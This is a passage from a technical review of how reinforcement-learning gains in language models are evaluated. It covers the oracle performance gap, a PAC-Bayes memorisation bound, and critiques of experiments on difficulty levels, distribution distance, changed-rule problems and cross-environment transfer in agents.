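Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee, known as a PAC-Bayes bound. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)].

True accuracy is the model's average accuracy on new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. The expression after the minus sign is the penalty, the most that having seen the training questions could have inflated its accuracy on them.

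- m is the number of questions the model trained on. Four times as many questions halve the penalty.
- n is the number of attempts per question used to measure training accuracy. With many attempts, the factor (1 + 1/√n) is close to 1.
- Δ is the range of the reward, which is 1 when an attempt scores 0 or 1.
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, for example 0.05 for 95% confidence.
- C is the length of the update in bits, written in a code that the researchers fixed before seeing the training questions.

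The main part of the formula follows from a short argument. Take a model that somebody chose before seeing the questions. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its score on m questions exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Training is different because it chooses the update after seeing the questions. But there are only 2^C different updates of C bits, so the probability that any of them looks too good by t is at most 2^C × e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

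t = √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

The full formula includes the term 2 ln C because it allows updates of different lengths. The 2 in ln(2/δ) appears because the proof splits the accepted risk between two sources of chance, the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's attempts.

The table gives the penalty in percentage points for 95% confidence and many attempts per question. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, and an oracle would train on the test questions.

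| Length of the update | Ordinary training (7,473 questions) | Oracle (1,319 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| 208 bits (26 bytes) | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| 1,000 bits | 21.8 | 51.9 |
| 100,000 bits | over 100: no useful bound | over 100: no useful bound |

Suppose an oracle trained on the GSM8K test with a 208-bit update scores 90% on it. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on new questions is at least 65.5%, so at most 24.5 points of its score come from having seen the questions. Its lead over the ordinarily trained model can exceed 24.5 points only if the oracle is also better on new questions, or if the ordinary model happened to score below its true accuracy on the test. The oracle is unlikely to be better on new questions, because the ordinary model trained on more than five times as many questions.

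The oracles led by 0.94 and 0.15 points on GSM8K. A limit of 24.5 points, even if it applied to them, would be far too high to explain such small leads, and would rule out only very extensive memorisation.

The guarantee does not apply to Chen and colleagues' models. They did not report compressing their models' updates, and an update that stored a 16-bit change for each of 7 billion parameters would be 112 billion bits long. Zhu and colleagues had to build models with much smaller updates to get useful guarantees. They first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning in a fairly standard way. A "student" then learned to imitate the teacher's word choices while changing only 16 numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. They then rounded each number to one of five values, which reduced the updates to between 3,426 bits for programming and 7,987 bits for database queries.

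The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the guarantees were only 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. This was possible because the training sets were very large, with about 439,000 to 2.5 million questions. The mathematics student's update was 7,726 bits long. An update of that length would carry a penalty of 60 points with GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, and would have no useful bound with the 1,319 test questions. The teachers, which are more like the models developers use, may generalise just as well as the students, but the theorem gives no guarantee for them even with the large training sets.

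The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different distribution without labelled questions from it. If the researchers choose the model without looking at those questions, the questions can't influence the choice of update, so the terms with C disappear. With 1,000 such questions and many attempts at each, the penalty is 4.3 points, which is the uncertainty of an ordinary test score. This is why testing on unseen questions is much more informative than reasoning from the training score.

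Researchers could test whether small updates explain the small gap by training oracles that differ only in how many parameters they may change, from 13 to all of them. If small updates are the reason, the oracle's lead should grow as the update gets larger. If an oracle that can change every parameter still led by less than a point after training until its score stopped rising, the limited size of the update would not explain the small lead.

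### What each explanation predicts

Three experiments would distinguish between the explanations better than the existing results do. Each would train both an ordinary model and an oracle. The first would use a newly written test that matches the old one in type and difficulty. The second would replace every training question that closely resembles a test question with one that does not. The third would use only questions that the starting model never answers correctly in thousands of attempts. Each entry in the table describes what would happen if only the explanation in its row applied.

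| Explanation | Newly written test | De-duplicated split | Questions the starting model never solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the task | The ordinary model's score holds up and the gap stays near zero. | The gap stays near zero. | Ordinary training solves some of them by combining skills learned on easier questions. |
| The training set contains near-copies | The ordinary model's score falls and a gap opens. | A gap opens. | Neither model improves, because the copies are just as hard to solve and earn no rewards. |
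| Training brings out existing abilities | Both models gain about as much as before and the gap stays near zero. | The gap stays near zero. | Neither model solves them, so the gap is zero for lack of any gain. |
| The starting model has seen the test | The starting score and the gain from ordinary training both fall, and a gap may open. | Little changes, because the leak came before fine-tuning. | A leaked test has few such questions, and ordinary training does not help with them. |
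| The update carries little information | The oracle memorises little, but a smaller test leaves it more room to do so. | The oracle still memorises little. A gap can open only if the ordinary model loses skill. | The oracle cannot store many of the answers. The explanation makes no prediction about new skills. |

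## What failures can a near-zero gap hide?

An OPG near zero means that an ordinarily trained model and its oracle have about the same average score on one test. That average can hide poor results on the hardest questions, and it doesn't measure how either model would do on other topics or under unfamiliar rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* examines these possibilities in three experiments that vary the difficulty of the questions, their distance in meaning from the training data, and the mathematical rules that apply.

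Only the changed-rules experiment used models with a near-zero gap, the two that Chen and colleagues had trained on MATH. For the other two experiments, they trained new models on deliberately narrow sets of problems. Those two experiments show ways reinforcement learning can fail to generalise, but not whether the models with near-zero gaps fail in the same ways.

### Averages that hide the hardest questions

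For the difficulty experiment, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sort MATH problems into five levels using their own rubric instead of the dataset's official difficulty levels. Level 1 problems need one or two applications of a basic formula, level 3 problems need a plan that links several concepts, and level 5 problems need reasoning from first principles. The researchers trained five copies of each starting model, one per level, and scored every copy on the training questions of all five levels. Each copy is therefore a test-trained oracle for its own level. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models in per cent.

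| Training questions | Score on level 1 | On level 2 | On level 3 | On level 4 | On level 5 | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 78.6 |
| Level 2 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 79.6 |
| Level 3 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 56.5 | 79.8 |
| Level 4 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Level 5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 80.1 |
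| Nothing (starting model) | 95.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 77.1 |

The five trained models have averages within 1.5 points of each other, but the model trained on level 5 scored 64% on level 5 questions, and the other four trailed it by an average of 9.12 points. The corresponding gap was 2.62 points on level 1, 1.38 on level 2, 3.62 on level 3 and 5.62 on level 4. As an OPG, the gap is 2.7% on level 1 and 14.3% on level 5. The gap also rises for the 3-billion-parameter models, but by less, and is 4.9 points on level 5.

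The averages hide this because they combine a large gap on one level with small gaps on the others. The model trained on level 5 beat the model trained on level 1 by 12 points on level 5 and by 1 point on level 2. The two tied on level 3, and the level 5 model was behind by 3 points on level 4 and by 2.5 points on level 1. These differences add up to a lead of 7.5 points, which is an average of only 1.5 points over the five levels.

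Chen and colleagues conclude that the OPG in their main experiment was near zero because averaging also hid a gap there that "did not truly vanish". That doesn't follow, because the main model trained on MATH problems of every difficulty, whereas these models each trained on one level. The main model may match its oracle on hard questions as well as on easy ones. The researchers could check this without more training by splitting both models' existing scores by level.

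They also argue that skills learned on hard problems carry over to easy ones but not the other way round. Their evidence is that the model trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, while the model trained on level 1 scored only 52.0% on level 5. But the starting model already scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5. Neither model had improved on the other's questions, so the contrast shows only that level 5 is harder.

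#### Memorised answers or a transferable skill?

The model trained on level 5 scored 12 points higher than the starting model, but on questions it had practised. The gain may come partly from memorised answers and partly from a skill that would help with new questions. In a second test, the level 5 models were the target-trained oracles and answered separate questions, apparently 40 per level, since all the scores are multiples of 2.5%. The table compares the level 5 scores on the practised and separate questions.

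| Model size | Level 5 questions | Starting model | Trained on level 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Practised | 52.0 | 64.0 | 12.0 |
| 7B | New | 50.0 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 3B | Practised | 43.5 | 46.5 | 3.0 |
| 3B | New | 22.5 | 47.5 | 25.0 |

The small number of new questions probably explains the difference between the two models. Taken at face value, the results would mean that the larger model mostly memorised its training questions while the smaller one learned a skill that helped it far more on new questions than on those it had practised, and it would be strange if both were true.

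The larger model's 2.5-point gain on the 40 new questions is a single question. If the trained and untrained models disagreed on 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so the whole 12-point gain on the practised questions could have carried over to the new ones without showing up. The smaller model had an unusually low starting score on the new questions. Before training, it solved 43.5% of the practised questions but only 9 of the 40 new ones, where the same success rate would have given about 17, although Gemini had rated both sets as level 5. After training, its scores on the two sets were almost the same, so most of its 25-point gain on the new questions comes from that low starting score.

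Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on the new questions, which also favoured the trained models over the starting model on those questions. They do not describe a similar choice for the practised questions. There may also be a clerical error, because the 3-billion-parameter models trained on levels 4 and 5 have identical scores on all five levels of the new test.

The averages over all 200 new questions are a little more informative. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 81.0% and 81.5% after training on levels 4 and 5, compared with 79.0% for the starting model and 78% to 79% after training on easier levels. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 78.5% after training on either hard level, compared with 69.0% for the starting model and 72% to 77% after training on easier levels. Training on hard problems therefore gave the highest averages at both sizes, although the larger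 model gained at most five correct answers out of 200 over its starting point.

### Questions further from the training data

The distance experiment needed a way to measure how much one problem differs from another. Chen and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a small model that converts a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers trained it to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine distance is

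distance = 1 − (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. For instance, the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.2 apart.

The researchers encoded 44,785 mathematics problems and grouped them with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each problem to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its problems until the groups settle. They took the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one of the three large groups that resulted, and trained a model on these alone by reinforcement learning. They sorted the remaining 42,785 problems by distance from the middle of the training set, divided them into five equal bins, and drew 80 test questions at random from each. The table shows how many points the trained models gained over the starting models.

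| Model size | Nearest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 | +3.50 |

Both models gained less at each greater distance. If distance made no difference, a model's five gains would fall in this order only once in 120 times. The two models answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent, but the downward trend is still the more dependable part of the experiment.

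Chen and colleagues put more weight on the negative numbers in the farthest bin, which they call a "performance inversion", and conclude that specialising on one distribution can do active harm. But each question is worth 1.25 points, so the loss amounts to two questions for the larger model and three for the smaller one. If the trained and starting models disagreed on 10% of the 80 questions, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. The data fit a small loss, no change or a small gain. Because the bins are equal in size, the average of the five gains, shown in the last column, estimates the effect on the whole remaining collection. By that estimate, training on 2,000 closely related problems raised the larger model's score by 3.5 points and left the smaller model's about the same.

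The trend is clearer than its cause, because the researchers published only the gains, not the starting model's score in each bin. If the starting model already solved nearly all the distant questions, it had little left to gain on them. If those questions were much too hard for it, training on any problems might have helped little. Either could make the gains shrink even if distance itself had no effect.

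An embedding also captures topic and wording better than mathematical method. Word problems about trains and about filling a bath can lie far apart even when the same equation solves both. Changing one sign in an integral can change the technique it needs while barely moving its embedding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different encoder could produce different boundaries.

### Problems with changed rules

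The changed-rules experiment produced the largest drop. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the main mathematical rule behind each problem, invent a rule that contradicts it, state the new rule in the problem and write a new solution. A response counted as correct only if it followed the new rule and no other. The score of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the changed ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

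One problem replaces the usual order of operations with an order in which addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The task is to evaluate

f(x) = (3x − 2) / (x − 2),

and the solution takes x to be 0. Under the new rule, the subtraction in the numerator comes first:

1. Numerator: 3 × (0 − 2) = 3 × (−2) = −6.
2. Denominator: 0 − 2 = −2.
3. Result: −6 / −2 = 3.

The model multiplied first, as usual. It got 3 × 0 − 2 = −2 for the numerator and −2 for the denominator, and answered 1.

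Chen and colleagues call this "definitive evidence" that the model recites what it has memorised instead of reasoning. But the example is ambiguous, because many people read "3x" as one quantity and not as a multiplication still to be done, and the changed order does not settle which reading applies. Another problem defines average speed as time divided by distance and has a car cover 120 km in 2 hours. The official answer is 1/60 km/h, but the unit should be hours per kilometre. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, but their criteria did not include whether the official answer was right. Even so, errors of this kind would have to be very common to account for a drop of 28 to 34 points.

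A larger weakness is that the researchers give no scores for the starting models on the changed problems. Those models might have done just as badly, or worse, so the drop in the trained models' scores doesn't show what effect reinforcement learning had.

The comparison with ordinary problems is also flawed, because the changed problems come from only part of the ordinary set and the models' ordinary-rule scores on that part are missing. It is unclear which ordinary set the researchers used. In the difficulty experiment, the starting models averaged 79.0% and 69.0% on a balanced set of MATH problems. The MATH-trained models scored 74.8% and 64.2%, also on a balanced set of MATH problems. If the two sets are the same, training made the models worse.

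A wrong answer may also be a failed attempt to follow the new rule rather than a recited answer, because unfamiliar rules make problems longer and harder. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark with altered arithmetic, distinguishes these cases better by counting how often a model gives the answer that ordinary arithmetic would give. Less capable models fell back on ordinary arithmetic more often, even after seeing many worked examples of the new rule. Problems with an invented operation that contradicts nothing the model knows would be another useful control. If a model solved those but failed at altered multiplication, old habits would be the likely cause.

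### The same models before and after training

Other groups have altered mathematics problems and tested models both with and without reinforcement learning. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) replaced the numbers in competition problems with variables and made as many as five versions of each problem. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and the altered versions replace the 1s with other numbers. The same method solves every version, so this is a much milder change than a new rule.

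The headline average falls for the smaller models are 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These averages match the published scores only if they include the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no reinforcement learning, along with the five 7-billion-parameter models that did. Without it, the averages are about 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%. All these figures use a strict score that gives credit only if a model solves every version of a problem. A model that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so its score would fall by 59% even if the new numbers made the problems no harder for it. By the same strict measure, the starting model fell by 94.5% on the AMC problems.

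Yao and colleagues also report a "loose" score, the average accuracy over all versions, which avoids this problem. The table, calculated from those scores, shows how many points each trained model gained over its starting model on the original problems and on the altered ones. Oat-Zero has 7 billion parameters, and the other two have 32 billion each.

| Trained model | AMC 2023: original, altered | AIME 2024: original, altered | AIME 2025: original, altered |
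|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.7, 31.7 | 23.2, 14.4 | 4.4, 5.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.9, 58.3 | 42.9, 43.0 | 33.8, 29.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 53.3, 46.5 | 46.8, 39.0 | 23.0, 22.4 |

Across the nine comparisons, the average gain is 35.0 points on the original problems and 32.2 points on the altered ones, so about 92% of the improvement remained when the numbers were changed. The clearest exception is Oat-Zero on AIME 2024, where more than a third of the gain disappeared. The original sets contain only 30 or 40 problems each, so individual results are imprecise, but the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning mainly taught these models the answers to particular problems. The starting models also lost accuracy on the altered problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on the AMC set, which Yao and colleagues attribute to memorised material.

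The gains carry over much less well when a problem needs a different method. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also the larger starting model in the OPG experiments, with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time. Programs generated the problems from templates, so the researchers could control exactly how the test differed from the training set. They made three kinds of change.

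- *More complex versions of the same problem.* After training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle, the model improved by 61 points on new puzzles at those levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. There were limits even within one type of problem. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even when training covered levels one to four.
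- *Combinations of two skills.* The model practised each skill separately, and the test problems required both. It usually became good at the separate skills, but on the combined problems it improved by about 6 points at most in most cases. Practice at common divisors and at finding the roots of polynomials brought no improvement on problems that needed both.
- *Problems that call for a new strategy.* The model might practise counting the words that can be made from a few letters by working through the cases. A test problem then asks how many words of length n can be made from three letters when each may appear at most n − 1 times. Working through the cases is slow, but there is a shortcut: count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout. Accuracy on most problems of this kind stayed near zero after training.

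One of the new-strategy tests gives a better example of harm than the distance experiment. It concerned the rank of a matrix, or how many of its rows are independent of one another. Training raised accuracy on the practised kind of problem by 56 points, but on problems that needed a different approach, accuracy fell by 30 points, from about 70%. This is one of several settings, but it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and the loss is far bigger than two or three questions out of 80.

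Evidence about ignored instructions is weaker. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) added unusual conditions to AIME and MATH-500 problems and simplified some well-known puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, which is the answer to the original puzzle. On the altered MATH-500 problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 34.8% and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 40.9%, each with a margin of 5.7 points. On the altered AIME problems, they scored 42.5% and 45.8%, with margins of about 7 points.

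Jang and colleagues also had another model judge whether each response recognised the added condition. On the AIME problems, QwQ-32B recognised it more often than the comparison model (82% against 76%), but answered correctly less often when it did (49% against 59%). This fits the idea that a reasoning model can understand an instruction and still revert to a familiar method. But the margins of error overlap, and the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the result does little to make up for the missing starting scores in the changed-rules experiment.

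### The three principles for better benchmarks

Chen and colleagues draw three recommendations from their experiments: benchmarks should separate results by difficulty, include questions from outside the training distribution, and contain problems whose stated rules conflict with what a model has memorised. (Their abstract gives a slightly different list, with "sufficient difficulty" and "balanced evaluation" in place of the first and last.)

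The case for reporting results by difficulty is the strongest, and it hardly depends on the experiment. An average over easy and hard questions can conceal a difference on the hard ones, and publishing the separate scores takes no extra work. Measuring them precisely, however, takes many questions. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 850 questions per level, or more than 4,000 for five levels. With 40 per level, as in Chen and colleagues' own test of new questions, the differences between models would be mostly noise. The levels also need a sounder basis than one language model's rating, such as the share of attempts that the starting model gets right.

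There is good evidence for testing outside the training distribution, though more of it comes from *OMEGA* than from the distance experiment. The model trained in *OMEGA* improved greatly on familiar problems, less on harder ones and hardly at all on those that needed a new strategy. A test set drawn from the training templates would have shown only the first result. In *VAR-MATH*, however, most of the gains survived a change of numbers, so a benchmark has to specify which kind of change it tests. A single "robustness" score that mixed new numbers, new topics and new strategies would hide failures just as a single average does. The matrix-rank result supports the further claim that narrow training makes models worse elsewhere, but this is not yet established as a general pattern.

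The recommendation to include problems with changed rules has the least support. Such problems test something useful, since people sometimes need a model to follow unusual definitions or instructions. But a model that fails them may still reason well under ordinary rules, so a low score doesn't prove that its usual correct answers are recited. There is also no evidence yet that reinforcement learning makes this failure more common. Chen and colleagues could test this by running the two starting models on their existing changed problems and counting how many of each model's wrong answers match the old rule.

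## How can an oracle measure generalisation to a different distribution?

A model with an OPG near zero on GSM8K could have any level of skill at geometry or web search. To measure transfer to tasks like these, researchers need a test from the distribution they care about and a third model, the target-trained oracle.

### Three models and two differences

In an example where the source is algebra and the target is geometry, a researcher takes three copies of one starting model and trains each in the same way on different questions. The source-trained model practises on algebra questions. The target-trained oracle practises on geometry questions that are not in the test. The test-trained oracle practises on the geometry test itself. All three then take the geometry test, and the total gap splits into two parts:

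test-trained − source-trained = (test-trained − target-trained) + (target-trained − source-trained).

The first bracket measures the gain from training on the test questions, because both oracles were trained on geometry but only one was trained on these problems. The second measures the performance lost to the shift, by comparing two models that weren't trained on the test, only one of which was trained on geometry.

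Suppose the source-trained model scores 60%, the target-trained oracle 72% and the test-trained oracle 75%. Of the 15-point gap, 3 points come from having seen the test questions and 12 from the distribution shift. The OPG is 15/75, or 20%. If the target-trained oracle scored 62% instead, the OPG would still be 20%, but 13 points would come from having seen the questions and 2 from the shift. Training on algebra would then have prepared the model for geometry nearly as well as training on geometry did.

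The starting model's score shows how much each kind of practice helped. If the starting score was 50%, algebra practice added 10 points and geometry practice added 22, so algebra practice brought 45% of the gain that geometry practice did. If the starting score was 59%, algebra practice added only 1 point and geometry practice added 13, which reduces the share to 8%. In both cases, the score after algebra practice is 12 points lower than after geometry practice.

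On a test of 500 questions, a 12-point cost would be well outside the margin of error, while a 3-point advantage might be chance.

If we compared one model's scores on a source test and a target test, the gap would again include any difference in difficulty between the tests, as the benchmark *Tape* shows. An agent tries to clear a row of 32 black or white cells by flipping one at each step, after which a hidden rule updates the whole row. Agents train under some rules and face others in the test. Agents trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded 7.3% of the time under the training rules and 4.8% under the new ones. But 22 of the 30 test rules produce chaotic patterns. In one check, even a planner that knew the rule failed in all 22 attempts under chaotic rules and succeeded in 2 of 8 under the others. Some of the drop in the agents' success rate may therefore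 come from harder rules.

For six rules, *Tape* also includes target-trained oracles, which are agents that practised only under the rule they later faced. They succeeded almost every time under two of the rules and never under the other four. If the same algorithms fail under one of those four rules after practising on different ones, that is therefore not evidence of poor generalisation. Another algorithm might succeed there. On a row of 16 cells, agents that inferred the rule from their recent moves succeeded in 94% to 95% of attempts under two chaotic rules, while agents without that ability succeeded in 1% to 2%, although both had practised under the same rule. The drop in performance caused by a shift therefore depends on the training method as well as on the two distributions.

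### The formal definition

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, define the gap mathematically. Let p be the source and q the target. Let J_q(π) be the average reward that a model π earns on questions from q. If π_p is the version of the model that maximises reward on the source and π_q the version that maximises it on the target, then

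gap(p, q) = J_q(π_q) − J_q(π_p).

This measure is the best achievable reward on the target distribution minus the reward that the model optimised for the source distribution gets there. It corresponds to the drop in reward caused by the shift in distribution in the three-model design. It has no term for having seen the test, because q is the whole distribution rather than a particular set of questions.

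Zhang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gap. For a single question, the difference between the two models' average rewards is

Σ [π_q(y) − π_p(y)] × R(y),

where the sum covers every possible response y, π(y) is the probability that a model gives that response, and R(y) is its reward. The sum is largest if every response that π_q favours earns the maximum reward and every other response earns nothing. It then equals the maximum reward times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of responses. Averaging over the target questions gives the limit. If one model answers correctly with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, and they differ in no other way, the distance is 0.3 and the gap is also 0.3. But two models that always write different correct solutions have a distance of 1 and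 a gap of zero. A large distance therefore does not imply a large gap, and researchers still have to measure the rewards.

The definition assumes perfect optimisation, so the gap cannot be negative. In practice, an oracle trained on the target distribution only approximates π_q and often performs worse than it, so the measured gap can be negative.

The definition also doesn't specify which source-optimised model it refers to, since many behaviours can earn full reward on the source but differ on the target. In one case from the paper, an agent had to decide which of two categories was more common in a file of 787 questions. It asked a helper model to count each category, received the counts 12 and 1, and gave an answer that happened to be right, so it earned the same reward as an agent that had counted properly. On a file eight times as long, the trained agent sent the same two requests,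 received the same two counts and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

### What the three models must have in common

The comparison is fair only if the models differ only in their training questions, and the amount of training is the easiest thing to get wrong. In the main OPG experiment, the ordinary GSM8K model had more than five times as much training as the oracle. If a target-trained oracle had a similar amount of extra training over a test-trained one, the measured advantage of having seen the test questions would be too small or even negative. To avoid this, a researcher with 3,000 target questions could use 1,000 as the test, 1,000 to train the target-trained oracle and 1,000 for validation, then draw 1,000 source questions and give each model the same number of passes, attempts and updates.

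When tuning the models, the researcher should try the same number of settings for each, but should choose the source-trained model's settings and checkpoint by its score on source questions. Using target questions for that choice would give the model information about the target that it is supposed to lack. For both oracles, the researcher can use the target validation set to choose settings and checkpoints. Choosing the test-trained oracle's checkpoint by its test score would give it an extra advantage unrelated to training.

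All three models must also start from the same model, but this doesn't remove the effect of pre-training. If the starting model was pre-trained on a lot of geometry, the algebra-trained model may do well on geometry without having transferred anything from algebra. The starting model's score on the target test reflects some of this knowledge, but not the knowledge the model can't yet use.

None of the studies described below trains all three models. They compare source-trained and target-trained models, so they can estimate how much a shift lowers performance but not how much a model gains from having seen the test.

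### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, made a comparison of this kind without reinforcement learning. They wanted to know how to train models for problems that are too hard for people to label reliably, and whether easier problems would do instead. Their measure was

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained),

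with every score taken on hard questions. It has the same form as the share of gain recovered and as the performance gap recovered of Burns and colleagues. The hard-trained model is the target-trained oracle.

The main model was Llama-2-70b, tested on school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and GSM8K. The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They adapted the model by putting up to ten solved examples in its prompt, training a simple classifier on its internal activity, or fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. With solved examples in the prompt, easy examples worked as well as hard ones on the school and college science questions.

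The share of the gap recovered fell when the source was further from the target. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade science examples recovered 74%, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%. GSM8K was a partial exception for fine-tuning, because models trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones than models trained on hard problems. The two groups did equally well on the full range of problems, so an overall average would have hidden the difference.

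The oracle in these experiments was trained on only 160 examples, both as a classifier and with fine-tuning. Hard questions were scarce, with only 603 at college level, and the researchers needed most of them for the test. A thousand hard examples might have raised the oracle's score and lowered the share. Hase and colleagues think that such small training sets mainly bring out knowledge the model already has. They also could not rule out that the model had memorised some of the test questions in pre-training.

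They also compared easy and hard data at equal cost instead of equal size. When hard examples cost twice as much to collect, training on easy data gave the higher score on hard questions more often than not. Easy data also did better in one test where 20% of the hard labels and 10% of the easy ones were wrong. Equal size is the right condition for measuring how much a shift lowers the score, but someone deciding which data to buy needs the comparison at equal cost.

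*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with GRPO, using the same two Qwen2.5 starting models as the OPG experiments. The models acted as agents, taking a series of actions and receiving a response after each. The five environments were a shopping website (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The researchers labelled tasks as easy or hard according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. They then trained models on either easy or hard tasks and tested them on both. The table gives scores on the hard test tasks, and its last column gives the supervision gap recovered, calculated from those scores.

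| Environment | Size | Start | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3B | 10.6 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 88% |
| WebShop | 7B | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 3B | 6.5 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 81% |
| SearchQA | 7B | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 3B | 2.3 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 118% |
| TextCraft | 7B | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 3B | 8.0 | 82.0 | 92.9 | 87% |
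| ALFWorld | 7B | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 3B | 48.0 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 106% |
| BabyAI | 7B | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

The average share is 90%. Most of the gains are large, so these ratios are steadier than the ones for DeepScaler in the OPG experiments. An agent that starts at 10% on a shopping site probably has to learn how the site works first, and easy tasks can teach that as well as hard ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with five levels of mathematics problems, the model had no such interface to learn, and training on easy problems helped less.

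The 3-billion-parameter result on TextCraft shows how an oracle trained on the target tasks can fail to give an upper limit on performance. Before training, this model solved 2.3% of the hard tasks. If every hard task had that success rate, only 17% of groups of eight attempts, the group size Xi and colleagues used, would contain a success, and GRPO would learn nothing from the rewards in the other groups. Easy tasks provided more successes to learn from, and training on them led to a higher score on hard tasks than training on the hard tasks themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 16%, which by the same calculation gives a 75% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and it did better when trained on hard tasks than on easy ones. Training it on easy tasks and then on hard ones raised its score to 64.0%, so the 57.3% from hard tasks alone was not its limit either.

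### From one environment to another

The results are very different when the whole environment changes. Xi and colleagues trained a model in each of five environments and tested each model in all five. The table shows how many points each 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost compared with the starting model. The bold figures are for the target-trained oracles, the models tested in the environment they trained in.

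| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The target-trained models gained 41.5 points on average. Models trained in other environments gained 3.4 points in the same target environments, or 8% as much. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points, a ratio of 7%. The same training method and starting models therefore recovered about nine-tenths of the oracle's gain across difficulty levels but less than a tenth across environments, so a gap near zero within one environment would not have predicted the gap in the others.

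Results varied widely around the average. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in any of the other environments raised its BabyAI score by between 27% and 61% of the oracle's gain, so some of the skills it needed for BabyAI were probably not specific to that environment. No other environment raised its SearchQA score by more than about two points. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in the background knowledge, observations and available actions in each environment. They also found that one model could do well in all the environments after training on a mixture of them, so the tasks don't seriously conflict. In domain-adaptation terms, a single model with low error on both source and target exists, but training on the source alone doesn't find it.

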